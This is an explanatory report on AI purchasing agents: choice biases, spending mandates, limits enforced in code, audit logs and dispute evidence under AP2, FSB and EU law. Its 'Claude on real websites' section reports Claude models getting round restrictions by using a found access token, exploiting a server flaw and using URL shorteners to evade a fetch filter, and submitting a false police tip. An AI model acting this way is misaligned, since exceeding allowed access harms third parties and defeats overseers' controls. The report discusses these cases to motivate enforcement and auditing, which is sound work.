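When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many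 they could see. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times more advantage from replying quickly than from offering better quality.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the effect of longer lists comes partly from the design of their market. A short list of approved suppliers limits the damage from a bad choice, and it may also help the agent choose well if the effect holds more widely.

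*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes randomised trials of how AI agents choose products. The researchers shuffled the products on a shopping page, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "sponsored". A product's position on the page had a large effect on whether an agent chose it, and different models favoured different positions. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites this work as finding that Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini made 77% of their selections from the top half of the page. With the products in random order, a buyer who ignored position would make about half of their selections there.

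The food company could reduce the effect of this bias without improving the agent. Ordinary software can sort comparable offers by price per tray before the model sees them, so that an agent biased toward the first offer picks the cheapest.

Orders are also harder to get right when the items have to work together. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested agents on filling a basket within a budget, using coupons. The agents struggled most with tracking requirements that build up across items and with choosing between coupons that cannot be combined. Configurations with extended reasoning generally did better, but not always. The finance director has the same kind of problem if her trays have to fit particular lids and a particular sealing machine, because every item can be on the permitted list and the set can still be useless.

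A company that tests its own agent should check for spending too little to do the job as well as overspending. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) is designed to detect both. It charges agents 18 units for a keyword search, 260 for a deep research agent and 520 for calling a person. Each task has a sensible solution and a contrasting one that either uses an expensive tool needlessly or relies on a cheap one that can't do the job.

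The 2025 experiments used models well behind those a company would use now, so their exact error rates are not reliable estimates for current models. The biases are still worth testing for, because a biased order can satisfy every constraint in the mandate. Hostile text that an agent reads can also steer it to any choice the mandate permits.

### Claude on real websites

These experiments measured poor choices among permitted options. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a different failure, in which its Claude models got around restrictions on real websites and servers. The company calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police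 a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for its data, and the model avoided paying by querying the database with a token it had found in the agency's public dashboard. In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found and exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run its own commands there. Both models were trying to finish ordinary tasks, and nobody had asked them to take these actions.

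No instruction prohibited the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, so it was not a workaround. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and did not mean to mislead anyone.

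This closely resembles the order for the packaging trays. The action broke none of the prohibitions on a sensible list, but anyone asked beforehand would have said no.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and a handful of cases can't show how often an agent behaves this way. The company thinks clearer wording about the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of them, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that screen what a model does.

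### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

The finance director can write "never pay more than €10,000" in the agent's prompt, the instructions that its language model reads. This works only if the model interprets the instruction correctly, still takes it into account hours later and follows it. The company can also have its signing program refuse larger payments, which works even if the agent has not been told about the limit.

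The evidence favours using code to enforce any limit that a program can test. Shopping agents kept favouring certain positions after researchers told them not to, and Claude went around restrictions it had run into. Anthropic's response relied heavily on enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic also built software that, in tests, blocked every case it had described, and it acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

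But code enforces only what it tests. Some of Anthropic's models used URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. A shortened address redirects to another, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. The food company could have the same gap if its list of approved suppliers includes an online marketplace, where the agent may be able to buy from thousands of sellers that nobody has approved.

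A prompt can also include instructions that no program could test, such as "if an order looks odd, ask the purchasing manager first". The agent may not always comply, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add. The company should also put the enforced limits in the prompt. If the €10,000 limit is missing, the agent will keep preparing orders that the signing program refuses, and a persistent agent may then look for another way to buy the goods.

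For the same reason, a refusal should come with a next step, such as reporting the order to the finance director and moving on to the next one. The company should also block ways of ordering that bypass the signing program. For example, if a supplier's website has the company's card on file, the agent may be able to place the €14,000 order there.

### Making a wrong guess cheaper

Supporters of mandates can reply that a mandate doesn't have to capture every wish if mistakes made under it do little harm. They would have the agent explain its understanding before anyone signs, and would keep the mandate short, the totals small and the purchases easy to reverse.

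Under AP2, an agent that will buy in the user's absence must first play back its interpretation of the user's request, and the user must approve it. This playback helps more when it is specific. "I will buy packaging for current products" is easy to approve without thinking. "I will reorder trays for these 14 products when stocks fall below three weeks" gives the finance director a list, and she may notice a product that the company is about to drop. The playback can't help if the company decides a week after she signs to drop a product, because it was correct when she approved it.

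A shorter mandate helps with some of these later changes. If the company drops a product on a random day, the finance director's next signing is on average 15 days away under a 30-day mandate and 3.5 days away under a weekly one. If the agent reorders the trays once every 30 days, the chance that it places a useless order before she next signs falls from 50% to about 12%. This assumes that she reconsiders the list each time instead of renewing the mandate out of habit.

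Low limits on total spending are more dependable because they don't need anyone to pay attention. With a separate budget of €15,000 a month for printed packaging, the agent could make the €9,600 mistake only once a month.

Easy reversal works best if the company insists on it before the purchase. The sample order in AP2's documentation includes the merchant's return policy, "30-day returns", in the part that the merchant signs. The company could define a constraint that permits orders above €5,000 only if the supplier accepts returns, but suppliers would first have to state their policies in a form that a program can read. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and a 30-day return period would have ended by then.

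This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary purchases, where the worst result is a known sum of money. It is much weaker for a false statement to the police or a dismissal letter, which have no price to cap and can't be sent back. It also does little about small, steady losses. If the agent's preference for the first supplier on the page costs the food company 2% on every order, the company loses about €100,000 over the 30-day mandate. No single order would look wrong enough to return, so the company would find the loss only by regularly comparing what the agent paid with the other approved suppliers' prices.

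## What an auditor or a court can reconstruct afterwards

A year after the agent bought the packaging trays, the food company may be suing its vendor, or an auditor may be asking why the payment went out. The court or auditor then has to work out what happened from the records the companies kept.

If the finance director approved the order herself, most of the evidence is in the closed mandates, which carry her signature and show the supplier, the trays, the price and the means of payment. An investigator would still want to know what her screen displayed, because it may have differed from what she signed, as it did for the Bybit signers. The company should keep a copy of the displayed text with each signature.

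A purchase under a mandate leaves evidence in several places, and an investigator needs all of it.

| Record | What it settles about the €14,000 payment |
|---|---|
| The signed limits | Whether the finance director set a limit of €10,000 |
| The version in force | Whether anyone had changed that limit by the time of the payment |
| The action | What the agent ordered and paid, and when |
| The check of each constraint | Whether a program compared the amount with the limit, and with what result |
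| Any revocation | Whether she had already cancelled the mandate, and whom the company had told |

Without the second record, for example, the company can prove that she signed a €10,000 limit on 1 March but not that it still applied on 20 March. But a mandate with recorded checks leaves better evidence in one respect, because it shows which tests the order had to pass, while her signature on a single order doesn't show why she approved it.

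The company could also ask the agent why it bought the trays. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, warns that "in a dispute that explanation is worth very little". Neely sells advice on AI governance, but the point is sound. A language model generates its explanation when asked, and the explanation may not match what led to the order. A note the agent wrote before ordering, such as "this price is probably a misprint", is much stronger evidence.

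### AP2's dispute evidence

Version 0.1 of AP2 includes a table of six kinds of dispute and the main evidence for each. Its designers call the table "a helpful guide, not a binding contract of any kind", because each payment network sets its own liability rules.

| Dispute | Main evidence | At the food company |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer made the purchase but later calls it fraud | The mandate the buyer signed | The finance director's key signed the order or the limits |
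| The agent picked the wrong item and the buyer approved it | The signed cart, which lists the wrong item | She approved the trays |
| The agent bought something that violates the buyer's signed instructions | The instructions compared with the order | €14,000 is more than €10,000 |
| The merchant didn't deliver | A valid mandate and payment, with no proof of delivery | The trays never came |
| A fraudster took over the account | Signals from the login and the signing | Someone else used her key |
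| Someone altered the order on its way | Signatures that no longer match | The delivery address changed |

The order for the trays was an error within her original mandate, so it fits none of these rows. The third row would cover it only if the mandate included a limit that the order violated, such as "products we currently make".

A dishonest buyer and the victim of an account takeover can also present the same evidence, a valid signature that they deny making. An adjudicator has to use other signals, such as which device signed and from where, to tell them apart. A mandate therefore helps a company least when it needs to prove that an intruder acted.

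The table doesn't show who should pay, but under the principles that precede it, responsibility should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or card issuer. It should fall on the AI agent only if the agent got a decisive choice wrong. In that case the agent's provider would presumably pay, since software can't.

Version 0.2 of AP2 replaces the table with a procedure. An investigator collects both mandates and both receipts, then:

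1. verifies the checkout mandate as the supplier should have done, including its constraints
2. computes the hash of the supplier's signed checkout again
3. confirms that the checkout receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate
4. confirms that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout
5. confirms that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate

If every step succeeds, the mandates count as evidence of what the user and each company saw. They would prove that the supplier offered the trays at €9,600, that the agent accepted under the finance director's limits, and that the payment was for this order.

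Read literally, the procedure never compares a payment with her €10,000 limit. The fourth step applies the payment processor's rules, which test only whether the payment matches the order. The credential provider's rules include the comparison with the limit, so the €14,000 payment could pass all five steps. A careful investigator would also repeat the credential provider's check, which requires the open payment mandate.

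Obtaining the records may be harder than checking them. The agent or the supplier can provide the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor can provide the payment mandate and its receipt. Only the agent's side holds both sets of records. Version 0.2 does not cover dispute resolution, retention or retrieval, though its designers suggest that a later version could let a party request a missing checkout mandate automatically.

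Each company therefore decides how long to keep its part, subject to rules such as Visa's 120 days for order confirmations. In England, a party to an ordinary contract generally has six years to sue. The food company should keep its own copies for at least that long, along with the public keys and certificates needed to verify old signatures. It should also put a retention period in its supply contracts.

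### Three accurate records of a shirt

A dispute can remain unresolved even when every company has kept accurate records. Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in the three records links the charge to the task.

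The order could go through because the user had given the agent access to the account earlier, perhaps weeks before. The agent presented a valid access token, and the retailer couldn't see that day's instruction. Luitel thinks five conditions would have to hold for companies to settle such a case:

- A record ties the user's account to a particular agent, at a particular time, and to the task.
- The task has limits of its own.
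- Investigators can match the records across all the companies involved.
- Somebody checks the limits before each action.
- Anyone can detect later changes to the records.

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), a reprint of the same article, describes how this could work. The provider turns the user's request into limits that a program can test, here "no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider signs the limits together with a task reference, a random number that appears in every company's records of the job. At checkout, the retailer tests the order against the limits and refuses it. The provider also keeps the user's original words, in case its software translated them wrongly. Luitel wants the reference to be short-lived, because even a random number can link one person's activity across several companies.

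AP2's hashes already link an order to its payment and to the mandate. They wouldn't link the tray order to the decision to drop the product, which may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting. If the company wants to prove later what information was available to the agent, it has to record which version of the production list the signing program used for each order.

Public standards for this are at an early stage. Senator Warner's bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026 proposes to start with agents inside a single organisation. It defers work on agents that come from outside, as in the supplier's dispute with the food company.

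### Hash-chained logs and outside timestamps

A signature protects one record from alteration, but somebody could still delete a record or add one out of order. Racioppi addresses this in his Mandato system with a hash chain, in which the hash of each log entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, contents of entry *i*)

H is the hash function. Suppose the food company drops the product on 10 March, the agent orders the trays on 11 March, and the planning manager updates the production list a week late. The signing program writes three entries, shown below with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

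| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March: version 1 of the mandate takes effect | None | 7c41 |
| 2 | 11 March: trays, €9,600, product on the current list, permitted | 7c41 | e90b |
| 3 | 17 March: planning manager removes the product from the list | e90b | 25fa |

Under the cheapest-preventer rule, the vendor pays only if the agent had received the news before it placed the order, so €9,600 could depend on which of the last two log entries came first. Suppose the planning manager can edit the log and wants to make it look as if he updated the list in time.

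1. He moves his update so that it comes before the tray order. An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds that they no longer match.
2. He therefore recomputes the hash of every entry he has moved. The chain is consistent again, and the log by itself no longer gives him away.
3. At midnight on 11 March, however, the company had sent its latest hash, e90b, to an outside timestamping service, which signed it with the date and time. The rewritten log has a different hash for that night, and he has no practical way to construct a false log that produces e90b. The auditor can tell that somebody changed the log after the timestamp.

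The service receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the company's purchases.

This method can't detect changes made before the next timestamp. If the manager had inserted a false update on the evening of 11 March and dated it that morning, the service would have stamped the false version. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests more frequent timestamps or a second party's signature. With hourly timestamps, the manager would have had at most an hour to make such a change.

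The chain and the timestamp prove that the entries existed in this form by a certain time, but not that they were true. Entry 2 passes every test, although the company had dropped the product the day before. The chain and the timestamp also can't show whether buying the trays was wise, or reveal an action that the program never logged. For example, if the agent buys with a card stored on a supplier's website, the purchase bypasses Mandato's proxy and leaves no entry.

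For each decision, Mandato also records the version of the mandate it applied and the result of each test, so an auditor can repeat the decision. The log can store a hash in place of a sensitive value, such as a person's name. The company reveals the value only if a dispute requires it, and anyone can then check the value against the hash.

### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

Financial regulators began to consider these records in 2026. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Banks, trade associations, consultants and technology firms responded.

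Stephen T, an independent fraud specialist with two decades of experience who declares no product, wrote in *Response to Consultation* that the draft omits the risk of repudiation. He said it covers an agent's unauthorised or mistaken actions as they happen, but not later disputes in which a customer, a counterparty or the bank itself denies that anyone authorised the action. A bank that can't show who authorised what, within which limits, and what the agent did will face claims it can't defend against.

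Stephen T proposes that records of important actions should be attributable to a particular agent and its principal, tamper-evident, time-synchronised, and verifiable without relying only on the vendor's word. The parties to a transaction should also retain these records and be able to reconcile them with one another. A hash-chained log with outside timestamps would give the food company most of this, but reconciliation also depends on what records its suppliers and bank keep. He regards signed mandates as only one useful part of the evidence.

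*Response to Consultation*, by Foveal Risk Advisory, a New York consultancy that sells risk advice, also calls for records that let a reviewer reconstruct what a consumer authorised. It adds that a later review can't undo the harm if the payment system doesn't allow transfers to be reversed.

The board published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the consultation led to additions on AI agents and documentation. The 12 practices are voluntary and, as DIGIT lists them, call for appropriate documentation and records of AI use, but none specifically covers how to prove an agent's authority in a dispute.

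### How an auditor tests each arrangement

If the finance director signs every payment, the auditor has to test a person's work, usually by comparing a sample of payments with their invoices, contracts and delivery notes and judging whether she should have signed each one. Suppose the auditor examines 60 of the month's 1,300 approvals and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of all the approvals, or 65 payments, could still be unsound.

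Besides the signatures, the auditor needs evidence that the approver examined the orders, such as the time between signatures, the number of orders she refused and how often she caught planted errors. Sixty signatures in ten minutes would strongly suggest that she didn't examine them, but three minutes between signatures would be much weaker evidence that she did, because she might have spent the time on a phone call.

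Under a mandate, the auditor tests the limits. This involves three kinds of work:

| Test | What the auditor does at the food company |
|---|---|
| Design | Asks whether the limits fit the finance director's own authority, whether anyone vetted the approved suppliers, and which likely losses the limits would miss |
| Enforcement | Submits a payment of €10,001, then runs all 1,300 payments through the constraints again |
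| Changes | Compares every version of the mandate, the supplier list and the signing program with a signed approval |

A program runs the test of enforcement, so the test can cover every payment. It is certain to find the €14,000 payment, which a sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of including. But it will never find errors like the trays, which the auditor has to catch when testing the design. The auditor can do this by asking how the production list stays up to date, or by sampling purchases and asking the factory whether it needed them.

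Changes to payment limits are easy to overlook. Someone could raise a €10,000 limit to €20,000 for an hour, let one payment through and restore it, and an auditor who checked only at the end of the month would see a limit of €10,000. Stephen T wants companies to make changes to limits as detectable and attributable as payments that exceed them. He would also apply the same limits to every channel through which an agent can pay, because an intruder will look for one without them.

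American audit rules give similar weight to changes. Under AS 2201, the standard for auditing internal controls at listed companies, an auditor may rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed since then and the company's controls over access and program changes work. An auditor can't rely on an earlier test of a human approver in the same way, because a person's attention can fade even when nothing else changes. A mandate signed in advance is therefore generally cheaper to audit than approval of each action, provided the company controls changes well.

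### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that orders packaging isn't classed as high-risk, though it would be if the food company also used it to screen job applicants.

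Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. Other articles require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These articles don't require hash chains or outside timestamps. Racioppi argues that what matters under Article 12 is whether a company can show that its logs are complete and unaltered. That goes further than the text of the article, and he calls his comparison with the Act indicative, not legal advice.

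Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and they must be aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article doesn't generally require approval of each action, though it normally requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. Either kind of signature could therefore be part of effective oversight. A manager would fall short by approving 200 rejections unread or by signing a mandate for an agent that nobody can stop. Racioppi points out that a signed mandate at least records who decided that a class of actions could run unattended.

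These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Qualified signatures and seals

Under another EU law, the eIDAS regulation, a court may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic. But only a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state. To make a qualified signature, the signer needs a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified their identity.

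AP2 doesn't require a qualified signature. If the finance director signs her mandate with an ordinary passkey, a court can still consider the signature as evidence. But if she denies having signed, the party relying on the mandate may have to prove that the key was hers and that nobody else could use it. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, which would make her denial much harder to sustain, though national law determines what a handwritten signature proves.

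Design Pty Ltd's *Response to Consultation*, another submission to the Financial Stability Board, argues that the payment protocols have neglected this, because they specify the record of an approval but not the means of signing it. The Australian firm points out that a click, a log entry and a signed record aren't equivalent as evidence, and that verifying someone's identity doesn't establish that they meant to approve a particular act. It proposes a physical device that the signer carries, separate from their phone. The firm is developing such a device, so it has something to gain from the proposal. A separate device would make it harder for an intruder to sign in the finance director's name, but it wouldn't prove that she understood the order.

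The agent's own signatures have a different status because under eIDAS only a human being can be a signatory. A company can, however, create an electronic seal. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is unaltered and came from the company named in it, and a qualified timestamp creates a presumption that its date and time are correct. The food company could have its signing program add a qualified seal to every order the agent makes. This would give its suppliers strong proof of where each order came from, but the company would have more to disprove if an intruder gained control of the seal.
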